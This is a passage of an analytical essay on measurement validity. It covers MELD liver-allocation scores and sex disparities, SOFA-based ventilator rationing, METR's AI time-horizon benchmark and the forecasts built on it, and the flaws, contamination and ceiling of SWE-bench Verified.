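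MELD also put women at a disadvantage. *Validation of MELD3.0 in 2 centers from different continents* cites studies in which women had 30% higher odds of death than men and a 10% higher risk of being removed from the list because they had become too sick. *GEMA-Na and MELD 3.0 severity scores to address sex disparities* attributes the problem mainly to creatinine. Women have less muscle on average, so they produce less creatinine and get lower scores. If the patient with a score of 22 is a man, a woman with equally bad kidneys might have a creatinine of 1.2 instead of 1.5, which would give her a score of 20.

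The sources disagree about how much of the disparity in access began with MELD. *GEMA-Na and MELD 3.0* says that MELD created it. *Validation of MELD3.0* reports that women's transplant rate was 9% below men's before MELD and 14% below afterwards, which suggests that MELD widened an existing gap.

MELD 3.0, published in 2021 and adopted in 2023, gives women about 1.3 extra points. It also adds albumin, a protein made by the liver, and stops counting increases in creatinine above 3.0. For patients with normal sodium and albumin, the formula comes down to

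$$\text{MELD 3.0} = 1.33F + 4.56\ln B + 9.09\ln I + 11.14\ln C + 6$$

where $F$ is 1 for women and 0 for men. The man in the example now has a score of 22.2 and the woman 21.0, so the gap shrinks from about 2.1 points to 1.2. It does not close, partly because the new formula gives creatinine more weight.

MELD 3.0 discriminates only slightly better than MELD-Na overall, but an average over all patients can hide a substantial improvement for some of them. *From MASLD to MELD 3.0* gives a concordance statistic, a close relative of the AUC, of 0.869 for MELD 3.0 and 0.862 for MELD-Na. Yet MELD 3.0 would have moved 8.8% of the patients who died on the waiting list into a higher category, and most of those moved were women. *Validation of MELD3.0* likewise reports that the revised score correctly reclassified 15% of women and 4% of men.

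*Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation* reports that survival for women on the waiting list did not improve under the repaired score, MELD 3.0. *Validation of MELD 3.0 and ReMELD-Na scoring systems*, a German study in which MELD 3.0 predicted survival better than its predecessors, lists other obstacles for women, including smaller bodies and possible bias. A small patient may have to wait for a small enough liver even if her score is accurate. By Messick's test, that part of the harm does not come from a flaw in the score, so a better formula will not remove it.

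### The evidence available before each change

Before MELD was used to decide who got a liver, researchers had tested it on several groups of liver patients, using the outcome that mattered for the new rule. The states that used SOFA relied on its general association with mortality. They had no comparable evidence that it could rank people who all needed a ventilator, or that their tiers divided those people sensibly. Their use of SOFA is an example of use drift, though they were open about the rule they had adopted.

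Nobody could have tested SOFA on COVID-19 patients before the pandemic, which partly excuses the lack of validation. But the idea of rationing by SOFA was older, and a 2011 study cited by Miller and colleagues had already found the score of limited use for pandemic influenza. The 2014–15 records in which Miller and colleagues found the racial bias had been freely available to researchers since 2018, so a state could have checked its tiers against them before 2020.

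MELD's early studies also had a gap: they showed that the score ranked patients well overall, but not that it disadvantaged women, which the allocation formula did not correct until 2023. Officials could eventually measure and address the disadvantage because the transplant system records what happens to everyone on the waiting list. By contrast, Piscitello and colleagues found no state ventilator guideline that included plans for the state to evaluate its use in practice.

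## METR's time horizon as a forecasting tool

MELD predicts deaths within three months, which doctors can count. Some AI forecasters have a harder problem: they want to predict when AI models will carry out AI research on their own, which nobody has yet seen happen. Many forecasters have relied on the time horizon, a benchmark from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. The benchmark expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks the model can do.

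### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in March 2025 and enlarged its set of tasks to 228 in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. The calculation has four steps.

1. Skilled professionals do each task against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, so if one person needs 1 hour and another needs 4, the task counts as 2 hours long. Where METR has no usable times, it goes by an expert's estimate.
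2. The model attempts each task several times without help, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the model's chance of success $p$ on a task of length $t$:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

4. The length at which the curve passes through 50% is $h$, the model's time horizon.

The other parameter, $\beta$, sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Solving the equation for $t$ gives the horizon at any other success rate:

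$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For a model with $h = 4$ hours and $\beta = 0.6$, the 80% horizon is $4 \times (1/4)^{1/0.6} \approx 0.4$ hours, or about 24 minutes. A "four-hour" model is therefore fairly reliable only on tasks that take a person less than half an hour. At 99% the formula gives about 7 seconds, but that figure is not credible. Thomas Kwa, one of the measure's main authors, estimates in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) that METR would need around 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths to measure a 99% horizon.

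METR's time horizons are based on how long tasks take people. METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so a model's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

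### The trend that METR defends

METR plots each leading model's time horizon against its release date. If horizons double every $D$ days, then

$$\log_2 H(t) = \log_2 H_0 + \frac{t - t_0}{D}$$

and the points lie on a straight line when the vertical axis is logarithmic. For Kwa, the slope of this line was one of the two results that mattered most, at one doubling every six or seven months. The other was the date at which the line would reach tasks of one month, or 167 working hours, which METR put at 2030. He cares much less about the exact horizon of any one model.

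METR planned from the start to make forecasts, but it was forecasting the time horizon itself, which requires only that the trend continue and that METR can keep measuring it. Predicting when AI research will be automated takes several more inferences, from METR's tasks to the work researchers do, and from that work to a date when researchers are no longer needed.

The slope is robust to errors in the data. If METR's timekeeping makes every task look twice as long as it is, all the horizons double and the line moves up, but $D$ stays the same. An error that grows with task length does change $D$, but only slightly over a long range. METR's task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. If the shortest tasks are measured correctly but the longest are half as long as METR thinks, progress across the whole range amounts to 12.3 doublings, and the true doubling time is only 8%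 longer.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), posted on LessWrong in late November, reanalysed the data and reached a similar result. METR treats the human time for each task as exact and ignores failed human attempts. Allowing for both changed the doubling time by less than 10% in each of several versions of the analysis. The horizons themselves changed much more. Counting the failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have given harder tasks to stronger people, whose quick times would make the hardest tasks look too short and distort the doubling time. The public data do not include the information needed to test for this bias.

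Errors in estimated task lengths can still distort a trend over a short period. If the time horizon seems to have doubled only three times since some recent date, but the longest tasks are really half as long as METR thinks, it has doubled only twice and the doubling time is 50% longer. Kwa relays a similar warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham about the apparent acceleration in 2025. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take 8 hours or more, and had estimated the lengths of the rest.

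| Models included | Doubling time, original 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figure of 196 days for the larger set of tasks uses the older models' results from the smaller set. On both sets, progress looks faster when the trend is measured from a later date. But the change of tasks alone shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, and METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, found an acceleration on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields, which makes it easy to train models on them, so Epoch warns that other abilities may not have accelerated as much.

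Some evidence from elsewhere also supports exponential growth. METR found similar trends in other domains, though at very different levels. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the method to a different benchmark and finds that a single curve fits its data well. However, it relies on language models' guesses of how long people would take, and acknowledges that there is no ground truth to check those guesses against.

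### From a trend to a date

The best-known forecast to use the time horizon is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, in which AI models take over AI research and then improve very rapidly. The same group later built a more elaborate forecasting tool, the AI Futures model. Others have predicted dates more directly from METR's chart. *METR time horizons now 10x year* interpreted the 2026 version as showing that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, and said this suggested that artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as people in every area) was about three years away.

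Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, used the trend more cautiously. He had seen reasonable arguments that 2025 might bring very fast progress, perhaps an 8-hour horizon by August. The horizon's doubling time that year was about 135 days, compared with 210 historically. Greenblatt concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before, with no sudden jump, which is an inference close to what METR measures.

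A date for automated research depends much more on what happens beyond the data. Kwa accepts a good argument that growth must eventually become faster than exponential, because an AI that could do everything people can do would have an infinite time horizon, which a steady exponential never reaches. The AI Futures model has a parameter for this, the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor". Kwa points out that changing it can move the predicted arrival of the first "Automated Coder" from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data for estimating it.

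A simplified calculation shows why the parameter matters so much. If the next doubling takes $D$ months, and every later one takes $g$ times as long as the one before, then $n$ doublings take

$$T = D\,\frac{1 - g^n}{1 - g}$$

months, or simply $nD$ if $g = 1$. Ten doublings would take a model from 5 hours to about 5,000, which is two and a half years of full-time work. With a first doubling of 4 months:

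| $g$ | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.5 years |
| 0.9 | 2.2 years |
| 1.0 | 3.3 years |
| 1.1 | 5.3 years |

Telling 0.9 from 1.0 would take a long run of precise measurements, and the recent ones are few and noisy. METR's original paper compared curves and found that an exponential fitted the models of 2019 to early 2025 far better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. That fit does not rule out a gradual change afterwards.

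It is also unclear what a very long horizon would mean. METR's tasks are self-contained, while most work that takes people months involves other people. Kwa asks whether a model with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or could do it entirely alone. He says there is no right answer, because METR has no tasks in which the model works with a person. Validity theorists call this construct underrepresentation, because the task set leaves out part of what it is meant to measure. The part left out grows as tasks get longer.

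The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a further problem in the data that already exist. METR assumes that a task gets harder for AI by the same amount each time its human length doubles. Using results from 26 models, Nguyen and Fithian instead let the data determine the relationship:

$$\log\frac{p_j(t)}{1 - p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

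Here $\alpha_j$ is the ability of model $j$, and $f$ is a curve, the same for all models, that converts human time into difficulty for AI. METR's method is the special case where $f$ is a straight line. The fitted curve was nearly straight over most of its length but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes was hardly more difficult for the models than one that takes 3 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart. The new curves predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's method did, and the improvement was mostly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

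Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. When they rescaled the abilities $\alpha_j$ and plotted those instead, the points almost coincided with METR's. METR's chart may be a good record of general ability at software tasks, even where the minutes and hours on its axis are inaccurate. But a forecaster who extends the line past 30 hours assumes that $f$ stays linear there, and the two see no reason why it must. A flat stretch would make horizons rise quickly with little gain in ability, and a steep one would do the opposite. Nguyen and Fithian also assume that the tasks are representative of real work, which is what critics of the forecasts mostly attack.

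### Comparing one model with another

People compared each new model with the last. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Because two models attempt the same tasks, the errors in their scores partly cancel, but he sees little sense in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the old one. In January 2026, a change of tasks, with no change to the models, raised GPT-5's estimate by 55% and cut that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%.

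Statistical choices also affect the estimated horizons. In March 2026 METR removed a penalty on steep slopes that it had mistakenly included when fitting the curves. The penalty had made all the curves slightly too shallow and raised the horizons of the strongest models. Removing it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Alexander Barry of METR then tried other reasonable choices in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), mostly on Claude Opus 4.6, the top model at the time, which had a horizon of 12 hours.

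Barry's oddest result is that Opus 4.6 would have scored lower if it had done better on easy tasks. The model sometimes failed tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. When Barry changed those failures to successes in the data, its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve can only account for failures on easy tasks by sloping more gently, which also raises the success rate it predicts on long tasks. Without those failures, the curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Leaving out the publicly available tasks had a larger effect, cutting the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Barry found that this drop came almost entirely from a handful of optimisation problems, a kind of work at which the model was unusually good. The drop looks like contamination, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks.

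Most of Barry's alternatives stayed within METR's published intervals, which reflects the width of the intervals as much as the quality of the estimates. By May 2026, METR had added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The benchmark by then had few tasks left that the best models could not do.

A single score can still count against a forecast when the gap is wide enough. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a page of short posts on LessWrong, reported GPT-5's 80% horizon as 25 minutes. Another user replied that one of the curves in *AI 2027* had it at 4 hours by the end of the year, and did not see how any model could get there in time. A third user argued similarly from SWE-bench scores. The second user was right, since even Opus 4.6, released the following February, had an 80% horizon of only a little over an hour, and the most favourable of Barry's alternative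 curves would roughly double that.

### Investors and campaigners

The chart also reached people with no interest in the details. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (February 2026) described a tech world that seemed to hang on each update, and told listeners that AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. The chart showed the length of tasks doubling, which is a different claim. Kwa explains that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work that AI can take over. Even if a model needs help half as often, it will probably fail in more complicated ways that take a person longer to fix.

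It is hard to establish how far the chart has influenced investors. Nguyen and Fithian write only that it has "presumably" convinced many people of AI's future returns. Investors would need to know that longer horizons lead to more valuable work, and the evidence for that is poor. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs with known prices, OpenAI found that a job's price did not correlate with a model's success rate. Price should be a decent guide to the hours a job takes, and Kwa says he doesn't know why the correlation is missing. Nguyen and Fithian also cite a study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues, which found that human time was a weak predictor of AI success across a broad range of paid work. Horizons also differ between fields. They are similar for mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. Kwa estimates that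 Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about 2 minutes.

Supporters of a slowdown in AI development, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders, have also used the chart. The researcher Jacob Steinhardt has compared it to the Keeling Curve, the record of rising carbon dioxide that helped persuade governments that the climate was changing. Nguyen and Fithian object that the Keeling Curve shows a physical quantity, whereas a time horizon is a statistical estimate that depends on a choice of tasks and a model of difficulty.

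The campaigners need less precision than the investors, however. By the formula for inductive risk, someone who thinks being unprepared for rapid progress is four times as bad as preparing for it needlessly should prepare once the probability of rapid progress passes 20%. The long-run slope is good enough evidence that the probability is above that threshold, at least in software. But the slope is not evidence that more capable models will be dangerous or that a slowdown would make them safer, so campaigners have to argue for both on other grounds.

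### Whether longer horizons mean faster work

The natural criterion for the automation of research is how much AI speeds people up. METR tested this in a randomised trial in early 2025, in which experienced developers worked on their own open-source projects, with AI tools allowed for some tasks and forbidden for others. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* reports that the AI models slowed the developers by 19%. The developers believed afterwards that the tools had made them faster. At the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the leading models, had a time horizon of about an hour.

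The two findings are compatible. METR describes its horizons as closer to what a new hire or freelancer could do in the time, since the people it times have never seen the task before, whereas the developers in the trial knew their projects very well. A model that succeeds half the time can also help or hinder depending on what else the person has to do. Suppose a task takes 2 hours by hand. With AI, the developer spends 15 minutes writing instructions, 10 minutes waiting and 25 minutes checking, then does the whole task by hand if the model has failed. The average is $50 + 0.5 \times 120 = 110$ minutes, a saving of 8%. If checking takes 40 minutes, the average is 125 minutes and the developer is slower than before, though the model's time horizon is still 2 hours. Kwa says that converting horizons into a research speed-up would require detailed records of how people spend their time when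 they work with AI.

The trial is old, and its result should not be applied to current models. METR published an update in February 2026, listed in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). By then, many developers were unwilling to work without AI even for a study, so those who took part were no longer a fair sample. METR thought the tools had probably begun to save developers time.

More recent evidence from inside the AI companies is mixed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared the trend with figures that OpenAI and Google had released on how their own staff use AI. He estimated METR-style horizons for recent models from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed in real work and 41 times as long as Google's. He projected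 a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026, while the companies' own figures come to about 12 and 9 minutes.

Some of that gap probably comes from the 80% threshold, because real work includes requests that nobody could fulfil, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of requests are impossible, a model has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, so its 80% horizon will be very short however capable it is. Naam also compares the companies' data with figures converted from another index rather than with METR's own measurements. These problems seem unlikely to explain the whole 33-fold gap, and METR has long reported that models do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the results as a whole instead of running automatic tests. An 80% horizon is therefore a poor guide to how reliably a model will do office work.

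Evidence pointing the other way comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. This assessment changed the forecasts more than any point on METR's time-horizon chart had. In Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), the *AI 2027* team called it the biggest single influence on their new dates. All of them now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given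 it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

This improves validity because research speed is much closer to what the forecasters want to predict than success on software tasks is, so their argument needs fewer steps. But outsiders are less able to check it. Anthropic had the right to redact the report, and METR states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Some of the simpler forecasts that Lifland and colleagues present alongside their main model also extrapolate from staff reports of their own productivity. They concede that such reports may be too optimistic, and the results from developers in METR's first trial are a good reason to think so.

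### Forecasters who expected too little

People who distrust a measure can also go wrong by ignoring it. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR, wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) after Opus 4.6 came out. In January, her median guess for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 had been 24 hours. A few weeks later, she thought that was much too low. Opus 4.6 had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks in METR's set that would take people more than 8 hours. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, which are very well-specified projects but would take a person weeks or months. Cotra no longer found it plausible that models would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months.

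Her January guess was in line with METR's long-run trend but left out the faster growth of the last few years. The three doubling times give very different figures for November 2026 when applied to Opus 4.5's time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes on the larger set of tasks.

| Trend | Projected horizon after one year |
|---|---|
| Since 2019 (196 days) | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 (131 days) | 37 hours |
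| Since 2024 (89 days) | 92 hours |

By that November the best models were handling tasks of about 40 hours, which favours the middle row. But the match is weaker than it looks, because METR had changed its tasks again by then and the starting point was uncertain. If Opus 4.5 was at the top of its interval, about 12 hours, even the slowest trend gives 44 hours. Still, all three projections correctly showed horizons growing several times over within a year, and a forecaster who had dismissed the chart because of its wide intervals would have missed that.

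### The update of November 2026

Cotra had doubted that her colleagues could keep producing software tasks long enough to measure the best models. METR responded with a new set, described in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which includes tasks that would take people far longer than anything in the old one. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays METR's main findings that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, models would reach 167 hours around the middle of 2027, not in 2030 as METR's first paper projected. METR also states in the new paper's full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. It is harder to find people to do longer tasks against the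 clock, so METR has to rely more on estimates of how long they would take.

METR also added open-ended tasks that require judgment, a part of AI research that the earlier sets had mostly missed. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results. He co-wrote the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which predicts much slower change than *AI 2027* does.

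These tasks matter for the forecasts because a company that hands its research over to AI needs models that can choose a promising direction as well as carry out a plan. Developers improve models at coding and mathematics largely by having them practise on problems whose answers a computer can check. A research direction is much harder to check, since it may take months to prove right or wrong. If progress on checkable tasks carries over to judgment, the 3.6-month doubling time is a fair guide to the automation of research. If it doesn't, horizons could keep doubling for some time while people still have to decide what the models should work on.

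## SWE-bench Verified and its replacement

SWE-bench is a set of real programming problems whose solutions a computer can check. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a revised version from 2024, became standard in announcements of new models. OpenAI, which helped create the revised version, stopped using it in February 2026 and recommended a replacement, but withdrew that recommendation less than five months later.

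### From a bug report to a problem

Programmers develop much open-source software on GitHub, a website that keeps each project's code in a repository. A user who finds a bug or wants a new feature describes it in an "issue". Someone may then propose a change to the code, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. Good pull requests often include automatic tests, short programs that check whether the change works.

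Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects to build the *SWE-bench* benchmark. They kept those that maintainers had merged and that both resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and dropped every pull request for which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 problems.

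A model receives the text of the issue and the pre-fix code, which averages 438,000 lines. It has to edit the code without seeing the tests. A computer then runs the tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it, along with others (typically about 50) that check that nothing else has broken. The model solves the problem only if every test passes. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems.

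Jimenez and colleagues wanted a harder and more realistic benchmark than the ones models had already mastered, to help guide the development and use of language models. Their method needed little human work, so researchers could keep adding issues written after a model's training to address contamination. But companies adopted a version with a fixed set of issues, half of which date from 2020 or earlier.

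### How 1,699 problems became 500

Some of the original problems were nearly impossible. In one, a user reports that a setting has no effect. The tests pass only if the program displays a warning in the exact words that the maintainers had agreed on in a discussion the model cannot see.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the repair, which the company carried out with the benchmark's creators. OpenAI had 93 experienced Python developers review 1,699 randomly chosen problems. Three developers rated each problem separately, and OpenAI discarded any problem in which at least one of them found a serious fault. This removed 68.3% of the problems and left about 540. OpenAI then cut the set to 500 by keeping as many of the longest problems as possible and drawing the rest at random.

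OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the old one. The new set had a larger share of quick fixes, which alone could have raised the score. But scores also rose among problems estimated to take a similar time to fix, as they would if the reviewers had mainly removed impossible problems. In Kane's terms, OpenAI had found and strengthened a weak scoring inference.

### Safety, forecasts and jobs

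OpenAI did this work for a new purpose. At the time, its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, had a "Medium" risk level for models that could act on their own. A key part of that level was the ability to complete software tasks without help, which OpenAI tracked with several evaluations, including SWE-bench. The new use was not a clear case of use drift, because OpenAI stated the purpose, checked the grading, and warned that models had probably seen the problems in training and that the benchmark covered only a narrow part of the risk. But OpenAI still gave no evidence that success at fixing bugs is associated with the kind of autonomy that could be dangerous.

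Other people used the scores to judge how soon AI would take over programmers' work. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (June 2025) reviewed the benchmark's 500 problems for Epoch AI. They noted that AI leaders such as Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, expected coding to be largely automated that year. Their review gives little support for using the benchmark as evidence for that prediction. About 90% of the problems would take an experienced engineer less than an hour, and only three would take more than four hours. About 87% are bug fixes, and nearly half come from a single project, the web framework Django.

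Brand and Denain concluded that a near-perfect score would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects by themselves. That ability would free engineers for other work, such as designing systems and developing new features. The benchmark hardly covers this other work, which is severe construct underrepresentation when the score is used to support a claim about engineers' jobs.

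A score also depends on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. A custom scaffold raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 62.3% to 70.2%. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that Epoch AI found differences of up to 15 points for the same model. A customer who compares two companies' published figures may therefore be comparing their scaffolds.

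### The audit of February 2026

By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI suspected that the remaining problems were the cause. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found material flaws in 82 of them (59.4%).

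In 49 of these, the tests accept only one way of writing the solution. For example, one issue is about making a tool read Python's type hints. The tests require a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. In another 26, the tests check for things that the issue doesn't mention. For example, one pull request fixed three separate bugs, and its tests cover all three, but the model gets a description of only one. The last 7 have various other problems.

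Eighty-two problems are 16.4% of the benchmark, well above the 5 to 10% that Brand and Denain had estimated. They examined 40 problems that none of five leading systems could solve and extrapolated from those. OpenAI examined more problems, with more reviewers for each, so its figure is probably more accurate.

OpenAI also tested GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for contamination. It gave GPT-5 the details of each problem, including the human fix, and had it question each model for up to 15 turns to find out what the model had memorised. OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three models reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for at least some problems. Gemini did so when given little more than a problem's identification number. OpenAI published examples but no count for each model, so the audit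 shows that the models had memorised some answers but not how many points this added to their scores.

There is some evidence that knowledge from training helped considerably on the flawed problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them needs a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly require. The model's written reasoning included the fact that Django had introduced a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

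### A ceiling near 84%

A model that solves every sound problem and fails all 82 flawed ones would score

$$\frac{500 - 82}{500} = 83.6\%$$

The best score at the time, 80.9%, has a 95% margin of error of

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.809 \times 0.191}{500}} \approx 0.034$$

or 3.4 points, so its interval runs from 77.5% to 84.3% and includes the ceiling. If the leading model had failed all the flawed problems, it would already have solved about 97% of the sound ones. The benchmark could have been practically saturated while it still seemed to have 19 points left.

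Scores above 83.6% are harder to interpret. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the model's *System Card* (2026), gives its score on Verified as 93.9%, compared with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. That is about 470 problems, so the model must have solved at least 51 of the 82 flawed ones, but it is impossible to tell from the score how it did so. It may have remembered the fixes. It may also have guessed what the tests would check from each project's conventions, which is a real programming skill. And some of the flawed problems may simply be very hard, since OpenAI described them as "extremely difficult or impossible".

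Scores below the ceiling have a similar problem. Suppose model A solves 95% of the sound problems and none of the flawed ones, for a score of about 79%. Model B solves only 85% of the sound problems but has memorized solutions to 50 of the flawed ones, so it scores 81%. A's score understates its ability because of the flaws, and contamination inflates B's score enough to put it ahead, since memorization helps most on the flawed problems.

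Forecasts based on the scores share this uncertainty. A commenter on LessWrong's *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* converted Verified scores into time horizons like METR's. The increase in score from 80.8% to 93.9% raised the estimated horizon from 6 hours to 34.4 hours. The commenter had not published the method before because, without a known ceiling, the horizons "could really be anything". The 34-hour estimate is also a long extrapolation, since only three of the benchmark's problems take more than four hours.

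### Reasons to keep using Verified

Anthropic kept reporting scores on the benchmark after OpenAI stopped. According to *SWE-bench*, from the same notes on the system card, a Claude model examined each solution and estimated the probability that it came from memory. The model looked for verbatim code and distinctive comments, and ignored similarities that any competent programmer would produce. Anthropic then recalculated the scores without the suspicious solutions, using stricter and looser cutoffs. *Benchmark Contamination*, also from those notes, reports that Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead at every cutoff. Anthropic left out a separate benchmark of questions about images because it could not estimate the effect of contamination there.

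This is good evidence that Mythos Preview is better at programming than Opus 4.6, especially since it led by 24 points on the harder replacement benchmark. It is weaker evidence that the 93.9% score itself is accurate, because a model that has memorized only the name `edit_only` can write the rest of the code from scratch, and a search for copied passages may not catch it.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still publishes results on 484 of the 500 problems. Epoch AI cuts off internet access and deletes the later history of each project so that a model cannot look up the human fix while it works. These measures do not address what a model learned in training. The benchmark's own website, SWE-bench, still recommends the set for "reliable evaluation" of coding agents. The set may well be reliable for a developer checking whether a small model has improved from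 30% to 45%, since a ceiling of 84% hardly matters at those scores.

### Whether maintainers would merge the solutions

Even sound tests check only whether code works. Maintainers also care whether it is readable, follows the project's style and leaves unrelated code alone. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compared the two standards. Four maintainers from three of the twelve projects reviewed 296 solutions by five AI models, without being told who had written them. Of these solutions, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

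The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, all of which their projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model whose solutions the maintainers accept 34% of the time gets 50%. After this adjustment, the models' rates were on average 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the solutions that passed the tests. Many of these had poor code quality, but the maintainers also found some that broke other code or did not fix the bug.

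The adjustment is a little shaky because it relies on only 47 human fixes, and METR calculated its margins of error as if their 68% acceptance rate were exact. The gap was 35 percentage points before the adjustment and 24 afterward, which implies that the models passed the tests about 58% of the time and satisfied the maintainers about 23% of the time. The true acceptance rate for human fixes could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would still leave a large adjusted gap of 16 to 30 points.

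METR does not conclude that the models are unable to write acceptable code, because they had one attempt each and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might also fix many of the faults. The result is evidence against reading a score of 60% as "can resolve 60% of real issues", but it is weaker evidence against claims about the rate of progress. Acceptance rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the benchmark scores, but this difference was only weakly significant. It shrank to 4 points, with a very wide margin of error, when METR considered only models that had been the best at their release.

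METR's maintainers also reviewed 31 solutions that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected an acceptable solution. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but a flawed test can reject a solution that a maintainer would also reject for other reasons. So small a sample is also compatible with a true rate of almost 20%, and OpenAI had deliberately picked the problems most likely to be flawed.

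### The rise and fall of SWE-bench Pro

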